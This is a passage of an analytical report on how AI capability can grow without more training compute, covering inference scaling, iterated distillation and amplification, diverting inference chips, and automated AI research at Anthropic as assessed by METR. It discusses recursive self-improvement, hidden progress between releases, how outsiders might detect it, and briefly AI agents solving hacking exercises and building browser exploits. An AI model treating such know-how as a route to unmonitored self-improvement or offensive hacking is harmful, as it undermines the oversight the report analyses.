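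The o3 that customers could use from April 2025 scored lower than the December version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model and that customers could not buy as much computing per task as the December version had used. On puzzles that both the medium and high settings solved, the high setting used more tokens to reach the same answers. Anyone judging OpenAI by the product on sale would have underestimated the capability it had already demonstrated, and the company could have kept the December result private.

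### The exchange rate between training and running

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how much extra running compute makes up for less training. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty to cap training. He combined published test results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He then grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used on a test, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

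Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science test, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that reducing training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference, although the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 10^1.2. Both figures fall within the 10- to 100-fold range estimated earlier by Villalobos and Atkinson at Epoch AI, but the new estimate rests on a single score on a single test.

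Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer weights, so each token takes less arithmetic. If its developer followed the Chinchilla rule, the model would be about 2.8 times smaller, and using 14 to 25 times as many tokens would take only about 5 to 9 times as many FLOP.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many tasks the model does, because training happens once but every task requires inference. Training with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25 saves 9 × 10^24. Suppose a typical task takes the larger model 10^16 FLOP, enough for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size to write about 135,000 tokens. The smaller model's extra inference would then use up the saving after roughly 110 to 220 million tasks. A government with a few thousand important problems would never reach that number, though a company with a large customer base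 could reach it quickly.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a more direct comparison, since the same company released them on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, a tenfold increase in tokens raised the larger model's score by 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was mostly on harder tests, so for difficult problems, extra running time seems to be a poor substitute for training. But each estimate of these gains comes from just two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so a small error in one score could change the ratio a lot.

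Returns to extra tokens diminished in every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and could usually use more tokens before their scores stopped improving, but the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend. The tests may cause some of the flattening, since a model that already answers nearly every question correctly cannot score much higher.

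Few public results exist for any one combination of training compute, token budget and release date, and the training compute of most closed models is only an estimate. The tests lean towards science and mathematics. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated sampling, the method that o3 used on ARC-AGI, so the analysis may understate how much running compute can improve results when a good checker is available.

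### Agents that run for 100 million tokens

Most of the tests in that analysis are questions with short answers, but agents on longer jobs can use far more computing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, gave agents hacking exercises with 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets. With a 50-million-token limit, runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

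AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow hacking tasks, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when AISI increased the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The upper end of that scale is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more when it made its earlier horizon estimates. Still, a government that tested a rival's public model on a small budget could badly underestimate its capability.

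AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows with the time a person would take to do it, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. One AISI exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

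In the same exercise, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In this rough comparison, eighteen months of new models improved results much more than ten times the running compute, though the newer models also make the best use of a large budget.

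These results may not apply to other kinds of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes related tests of six models on software, mathematics and medicine. AISI reports that every model stopped improving on the medical benchmark within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

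*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared long runs with repeated sampling on four benchmarks, using budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated results on chess's Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Repeated sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, because the larger of two groups is ten times as likely to contain the best attempt if it has ten times as many attempts. In the long runs, agents kept improving across the whole range of budgets, but their rate of gain peaked and then declined. Beyond some length, starting a new attempt may therefore be a better use of tokens than extending the current one, provided that a checker can tell which attempt is best.

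### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that inference scaling could undermine rules that use training compute to identify dangerous models. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. *The Inference Gap* raises the same worry about developers who train just below a legal threshold and make up the difference with more inference compute.

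Ord's numbers fit the measured exchange rate. If replacing each tenfold increase in training compute takes 10^1.4 times as much inference compute, replacing a thousandfold increase would take 10^4.2, or about 16,000, times as much. But Ruiloba Portilla measured the rate over only one factor of 10, and it probably gets worse over three. Ord acknowledges that current methods often reach a plateau beyond which no amount of compute helps. AISI's hacking agents were still improving at 100 million tokens, but the strongest of them were among the best models of their time, so their results don't show how much a lightly trained model could improve.

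A model below a threshold can still be dangerous without matching the best one, because it only has to succeed at a particular task, and someone with few such tasks can spend heavily on each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an openly released Chinese model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Long runs can cost much less. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

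Ord's argument therefore holds in a weaker form than the 10^27 example suggests. Training compute is still useful for judging which models are the most capable, because heavily trained models also benefit from running longer. But it doesn't reliably show the most a given model can do on one task when its user is willing to pay for a longer run.

### Turning a temporary gain into a permanent one

The benefit of longer running normally lasts only as long as someone pays for the computing. Ord's other argument is that a developer could make it permanent by training on the results. The process has three steps:

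1. Run a model with far more computing than usual, so that it gives better answers than it could give quickly.
2. Train a model of the same size to produce those answers directly.
3. Start again with the new model.

AI safety researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind used it in 2017 to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go. A neural network guided a search through possible moves, and the search chose better moves than the network could alone. After every 25,000 games against itself, the program trained the network to predict the search's moves and each game's winner. Within 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without the search, the network was rated 3,055,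 about the level of a professional.

A language model could in principle do something similar. Suppose the model with a 2% chance of success per attempt makes 100 attempts at each of a million problems, and a reliable checker picks out the correct answers. If the attempts are independent, the model will find at least one correct answer to about 870,000 of the problems. A copy trained on those answers might solve many such problems at the first attempt, and the next round could use harder ones. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would need about 7 × 10^22 FLOP to generate all the attempts, or 2% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Similarly, the reinforcement learning behind R1 trained a model on its own checked attempts.

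How far such a loop can go is uncertain. Ord warns that it may level off after a few rounds, need a larger model each time or take years of engineering. In October 2025 he noted that no laboratory had yet been seen to make it work for language models. OpenAI reportedly trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, which would amount to one round. Go also has a perfect checker, because the rules always determine who won. In fields without a good checker, the loop would train the model on its own mistakes.

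Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that developers are ready to run such loops. Relative to the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for their training compute, models are shrinking by a factor of about 0.58 a year. The cost of reaching a given score on an index of general ability has been falling about 73-fold a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data. A more ordinary explanation for them is that companies want to serve their customers cheaply, and neither trend shows that a model trained on the data would be better than its predecessor.

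Diminishing returns weaken the argument about deployment, but they don't refute this one. A plateau limits what one model can do with more running time, but each round of the loop begins with a new model, whose plateau may be higher. If the loop works, a developer could make large advances between public releases. The compute used in the loop would count towards the new model's training compute, but only the developer would know the total.

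### Redirecting chips that serve customers

Any company that sells access to a model already runs it on a large fleet of chips, and can put part of that fleet to work on its own problems by changing only what the chips run. A run of 100 million tokens on a model of V3's size takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. One per cent of the chips at Colossus 2, working at a tenth of their peak speed, could do about 25,000 such runs a day. A leading model is probably larger than V3, so the same chips could do fewer runs, but a very small share of the site could still support a serious project.

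Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' total arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Someone who counted only FLOP would have underestimated the growth in capacity by a factor of about 1.8, because a FLOP count leaves out memory speed, which often limits inference. Outsiders could still have seen many of the data centres that house these chips, so the growth was not hidden. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that two more years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's best models.

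If a company diverted a large share of its chips to a secret project, customers might notice slower answers, tighter usage limits, higher prices or pressure to switch to smaller models. A foreign government could watch for these signs as a customer, but an ordinary chip shortage would look much the same. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller ones. A company could also avoid most of these signs by using chips that would otherwise sit idle at night or at weekends.

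The company's accounts might reveal more if they showed capacity growing much faster than sales. But this could have an innocent cause, because AI companies use their own products heavily. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson tracks rapid growth in such use by OpenAI's researchers.

A government or company without its own fleet of chips could rent one. Ord points out that the chips used for inference, unlike those used for a large training run, don't have to be close together, so a customer could spread the work over many data centres and providers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's supply is outside the frontier labs, so there are plenty of possible sellers.

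The number of chips still sets a limit, because a developer that uses 100 times as much computing on each task can do only a hundredth as many tasks with the same chips. A state could therefore redirect its existing chips to make thousands of very long attempts at the problems it cares about most without building anything new, but offering the same performance to millions of users would take far more hardware.

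## Automated AI research on a fixed stock of chips

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Fully automated AI research means AI systems designing and testing their successors with little or no human work. No developer has announced reaching that point. If one reached it, and each improved model did the research better than the last, capability might rise very quickly on chips the developer already owned.

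### What the 26% measures

Anthropic published the figure in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside measures of how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that counted as led by Claude. Such ratings take a lot of judgement. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and scored each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, but warned that it might have described some tasks wrongly and missed others.

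A share of the work is also not a measure of speed. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, research as a whole would have sped up by this factor:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the tasks left to people delay everything else.

Code output is no easier to interpret. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, analysed what an eightfold rise in the company's code output implied for the speed of its research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. As a commenter on Kwa's analysis pointed out, even if writing code took no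 time, researchers could then only double their output, completing twice as many projects with twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would therefore mean either that much of the new code adds little, or that code can partly replace other work, for instance by letting researchers test ideas they once had to think through.

Choosing what to work on may be the last part of AI research to be automated. In an internal Anthropic test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude tried to pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. People are most likely to choose badly at difficult points, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system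 that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

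METR's estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

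METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

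Anthropic's stock of chips was growing, however. For example, it took over all of Colossus 1 in May. METR's result therefore shows that AI can speed up research while hardware grows at about its usual rate. Nobody has measured what happens when hardware stops growing, so arguments about that case depend on a model.

### The feedback model

The usual model links the level of software to the effort that goes into improving it:

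growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, here the efficiency factor. R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out.

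While people do the research, R depends on how many of them a developer can hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed chips, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient can support twice as much research. Putting R proportional to A into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Growth now accelerates if the ratio r = λ ÷ β exceeds 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β set to 1, that factor is 0.87 at r = 1.2, so the doublings speed up. At r = 0.7 it is 1.23, and AI researchers still make progress, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

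The assumption that R grows in step with A is questionable. Running more AI researchers on the same chips requires more efficient inference, but most published estimates of software progress measure training efficiency. The two have often improved together, but they are separate quantities. Better models may also do better research, not just more of it, and the equation has no natural unit for research quality.

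### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the past, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort:

r ≈ ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effort)

Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of software progress, which is not known precisely. The table shows how r changes with that rate if research effort grew by an illustrative 2.5-fold a year.

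| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Where the rate comes from | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Byrnes's breakdown of nanochat, without hardware | 0.7 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | Anson Ho's judgement, February 2026 | 2.5 |

Choosing between figures that serious researchers defend can thus move r from well below the threshold to far above it. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, two researchers who have studied the feedback loop, pointed out that existing estimates of r assumed the threefold rate. Ho agrees and thinks the tenfold rate would raise those estimates several-fold. The formula above gives a smaller increase, a factor of about 2.1, but this would still move most estimates near 1 well above 1.

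That correction requires the two growth rates to cover the same years. Ho suspects that software progress may have sped up with the recent rise of post-training. If so, the threefold rate could have been right for the period over which researchers measured effort, and the tenfold rate should not be combined with those effort measurements.

Ho also gives a reason to think all the estimates are too high. The standard model has no term for the size of the training run, so it treats the gains from scaling up innovations such as the Transformer as the result of research effort. Excluding those gains leaves less progress due to research, which lowers r.

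### How far experiments hold back the loop

AI researchers would need little compute compared with the experiments they would want to run. One per cent of the chips at Colossus 2, at a tenth of their peak speed, could run about 600,000 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each writing 50 tokens a second. Even with a much larger model, the number of copies would far exceed any laboratory's research staff. Experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, if media reports about its spending are right. On a fixed stock of chips, a hundred times as many researchers would have to share the same number of experiments.

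A simple way to add this to the model is to split research effort into labour L and experiment compute C:

R = L^a × C^(1 − a)

With C fixed and L proportional to A, effort grows only as A^a, so the condition for acceleration becomes a × r > 1. If labour and experiments matter equally, a is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2, which is true only in the last row of the table above. This version also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing experiments. If only a large training run can settle some questions, extra labour eventually adds nothing.

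Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The number of large tests a developer can run therefore matters. The whole of Colossus 2, running at a third of its peak speed, could complete a 10^24 FLOP experiment in about 23 minutes, or about 60 a day, but it could complete only about 45 a year at the scale of Grok 4's training. Even a million AI researchers could raise those numbers only by making training more efficient.

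Another measure of the limit is how much faster human researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three estimates. Redwood, an AI safety group, guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times. Anthropic put the requirement at roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing, or about 40 times. If the relationship is a simple power law, researchers would have to work about 25, 64 or 1,600 times as fast to quadruple the pace.

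METR's later findings make Anthropic's figure hard to believe. If AI has already raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its old rate, either it made Anthropic's staff many times more productive within months, or a productivity gain much smaller than 40-fold was enough to produce that speedup. The second explanation is more likely, and it implies that compute has so far held research back less than Anthropic thought.

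### What past innovations cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for direct evidence on how much computing researchers need. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he consulted the original paper, added up the FLOP of every model trained for it, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

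Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total and ran on one machine with eight processors. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers could check without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, used negligible FLOP but ran on hardware with a combined speed of 5 × 10^16 operations a second, equivalent to about 50 Nvidia H100 chips.

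Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made under a strict compute limit. Capping total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have blocked about half of them, as would capping hardware at the equivalent of eight H100s, which fit in a single server. These figures overstate the effect of a cap, since researchers who knew about it could have run smaller experiments, stopped failing experiments earlier or let their machines run longer.

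The study omits some of the compute used to develop these methods. Published papers rarely describe the failed experiments that came before the successful ones, and many innovations needed later tests at larger scale, often in other papers. Barnett also had no access to the methods of closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out post-training. A developer with eight H100s could perhaps have invented half of these methods, but it would not have known which of them would work in a model the size of Llama 3.

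The compute and hardware needed to develop an innovation are also rising. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continues until 2028, the typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is a serious obstacle for a university, but Anthropic has 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 alone. For years, a leading developer with a fixed stock of chips would be limited mainly by the compute needed to check methods at full scale, rather than the compute needed to discover them.

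### Ways around the limit

Automated researchers might find improvements that need no large tests. Ho suggests that one could be better data, particularly better reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and automatic graders that a model practises on. Writing these mostly takes labour, which automated researchers would supply in abundance, and developers can test many of them at modest scale. This may be the most plausible route to fast progress on fixed hardware, although gains from better data may also depend on scale.

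Greater efficiency would also allow more experiments. If a new method reaches a given capability with a third of the compute, the same chips can run three times as many experiments at that level. This helps less than it seems to, because the most important experiments are at the frontier, which moves beyond that level.

An undiscovered design might also give a large gain at today's scale, or many small improvements might add up to one. Ho doubts that these are easy to find, since researchers have been looking for years. A far larger and more capable research force might still find them. Studying the evidence made Ho think an explosive feedback loop is less likely, but he does not think the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule one out.

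Recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A year in which hardware also grows would not test whether progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

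### From automation to a decisive lead

How long the loop would take depends on when full automation arrives and what happens afterwards. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's measurements. If the trend held, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of the year. The trend covers only a few months, and the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first, so Todd's dates are better read as early possibilities than as a forecast.

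The feedback model gives a rough timetable for the period after full automation. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, slightly faster than Ho's rate of tenfold a year. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.6 years | 19 months |
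| 1.0 | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 17 months | 26 days |
| 2.5 | 4.6 months | 11 minutes |

The last figure is unrealistic, because no developer can train and test a new model in 11 minutes. An r well above 1 cannot hold for the whole course of a real loop, since the length of a training run would at some point limit the speed of progress. But the first few doublings at high r could still happen, and three of them would raise efficiency eightfold in a little over four months.

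Published opinions also vary widely. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate happen within months. Ho puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software within one year at about 15%. At his rate of tenfold per year, that gain would ordinarily take five years.

A developer might gain an important lead well before full automation. If it works at 1.9 times the pace of a rival that hasn't sped up, it gains about eleven months of progress on that rival every year. Across METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, the yearly gain runs from about one month to 23 months. The rival is probably speeding up too, since OpenAI also reports that agents are accelerating its research, and a rival can recover some of the gap through distillation. There is no agreed point at which a lead becomes decisive. A lead of a few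 months probably wouldn't be decisive, given how quickly followers have caught up so far, but a thousandfold gain in efficiency before a rival could respond might be.

### What an outsider could notice

If a developer moved many chips from serving customers to running experiments, customers might notice worse service. Running the AI researchers themselves would take too few chips to have that effect.

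A developer's publishing and hiring would be ambiguous evidence that it had automated its research. A developer making fast progress this way would have good reason to publish less, but leading laboratories already keep most of their best methods secret, so a further drop would be hard to detect. It might hire fewer programmers because AI does their work, or more researchers because each can now direct hundreds of agents. Spending records would be more useful, because a sharp rise in the share of research spending that goes on computing rather than salaries would probably mean that machines were doing more of the work.

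Anyone who judged Anthropic only by its released models would also have underestimated the change. Mowshowitz argues that public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that view untenable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure even in public models.

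OpenAI published the trend in its models' pre-training loss in November, and Anthropic published its own in December (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If the loss suddenly began to fall faster, that could be a warning that research had sped up. But pre-training loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, where automated researchers might make much of their progress, and a developer can stop publishing the figures at any time.

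Even Anthropic's formal reports didn't give outsiders a clear picture of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company told the public that there was a speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

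METR could reach that view because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign government that treated automated research as a red line would have to judge the same question without the company's cooperation. Its best sources would be the company's staff and internal networks. With enough access to either, it might learn what METR learned, including that the people with the most data were still unsure whether the factor was closer to 1.3 or 3.

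## The five routes compared on the same hardware

Faster research and better answers after a thousand attempts are different kinds of gain, and comparing them takes a common yardstick. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. If it achieves 40% of the peak, a 90-day training run gives:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

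That is nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and about 60% of its estimate for Grok 4. The site would be somewhat larger than Huawei's at Horinger, so outsiders would probably know about it.

The table shows what each route could offer this developer. The chip times assume that the work spreads perfectly over all 100,000 chips, which it wouldn't in practice.

| Route | Size of gain | Compute needed | Time needed | Helps more | Trace |
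|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and data | About 10 times a year (2 to 50) | Little to discover many methods, a lot to test them at full scale | A year of research, then about three months to train a new model | Leaders, if anyone | Almost none, except purchases of data |
| Reinforcement learning | About 10 times, mostly once | 147,000 chip-hours for DeepSeek-R1, far more at leading developers now | 1.5 hours of chip time to repeat R1's | Leaders first, followers within months | Patterns in the chips' own logs |
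| Distillation | Several times for broad ability, more for narrow skills | 2 × 10^22 FLOP for 100 billion tokens and a model of DeepSeek-V3's size | About 10 minutes of chip time, plus collecting the answers | Followers | The provider's customer records |
| Inference scaling | Roughly 25 times the tokens replace 10 times the training | Grows with the number of tasks | Minutes to days per task | Whoever has the most chips, or the fewest tasks | Possibly worse service for customers |
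| Automated research | About 1.8 times the earlier pace at Anthropic | Few chips for the AI researchers, many for experiments | 7 hours of chip time per 10^24 FLOP experiment | Leaders | Staff, internal records and spending |

### What a year of efficiency gains adds

If the developer's methods and data improve for a year, the same run on the same chips has more effective compute.

| Efficiency gain | Effective compute of the 90-day run | Chips needed with the old methods |
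|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 300,000 |
| 10 times | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 1 million |
| 60 times | 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP | 6 million |

Colossus 2 has the computing power of a little over a million H100s. A tenfold gain would let 100,000 H100s do nearly what all of Colossus 2 could have done a year earlier, without the developer buying anything an outsider could see. The owner of Colossus 2 would probably have improved its methods by then too.

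The 60-fold figure, from Scher's trend lines, measures catch-up gains, and a rate like that is believable for a follower. If a follower reaches the leader's level seven months later with a tenth of the training compute, the compute needed for that level has fallen by a factor of 10^(12 ÷ 7), or about 52, per year. Chinese developers have done something close to this. But a follower's advantages don't help a leader build a model better than any that exists, so the 60-fold rate is no reason to think that 100,000 chips could do frontier work that would otherwise take 6 million.

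Catch-up rates also depend heavily on which model the follower is compared with. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on the capabilities index with 86 times less training compute. The two came out less than seven months apart, so the compute needed fell at a rate of about 3,000-fold a year. K2.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, which was released a month after Grok 4, and used only 11 times less compute. Much of the 86-fold difference therefore reflects how inefficiently xAI trained Grok 4.

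Threefold and tenfold are safer guesses for the frontier, although they too rest largely on models matching results that others had already achieved.

### Why the factors do not multiply

The gains in the first table may not multiply together. If they did, tenfold from algorithms and data, tenfold from reinforcement learning and fivefold from distillation would make a 500-fold gain, and 100,000 chips would do the work of 50 million.

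Combining these estimates counts the same progress several times. Ho's tenfold estimate covers all training, so it already includes reinforcement learning. The benchmark trends behind it include models trained partly on stronger models' outputs, although some studies tried to exclude such models. The tenfold gain from reasoning models also includes a factor of about three from longer thinking, which belongs under inference scaling.

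Automated research makes gains from the other routes arrive sooner. If research went twice as fast, two years of progress would fit into one, so a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold and a tenfold gain would become a hundredfold. Automation is thus the route most likely to bring catch-up rates to the frontier one day, but METR's estimate for Anthropic comes from a period when the company was also adding chips, so it can't simply be applied to efficiency alone.

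The routes also compete for hardware, since a chip that spends the 90 days on long answers or small experiments contributes nothing to the training run. For a rough forecast, it is better to use one broad efficiency factor for training and consider running time separately for each task.

### The record since 2023

No developer has yet taken the overall lead with far less computing power than its main rivals. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. The leading Chinese models of 2025 for which it gives estimates took between about 4 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, compared with 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5.

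Even R1 was further behind o1 than its mathematics scores suggested. It scored 139.3 on the index, while o1, released a month earlier, scored 142.7. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 3.4-point gap equals about three months of progress.

The nearest thing to an exception is GPT-5, an American model that scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training compute by these estimates, or a fifth by Epoch AI's earlier ones. All of these figures are speculative. OpenAI was also spending billions of dollars a year on research compute, so the result shows only that a well-resourced developer can outscore a competitor with a smaller final training run.

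Open-weight models have been closer to the frontier than Chinese models were on average. Epoch AI puts their average lag behind the best closed models since January 2026 at four months, and the gap in scores at 8 points. The frontier usually takes about seven months to gain 8 points, so the estimated lag depends heavily on the measure. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so this evidence is hardly independent of the evidence on Chinese models.

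### Whether efficiency can offset a tenfold gap

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

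In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. If the leader and the follower can both use an improvement, the gap remains, so an improvement narrows it only by helping the follower more.

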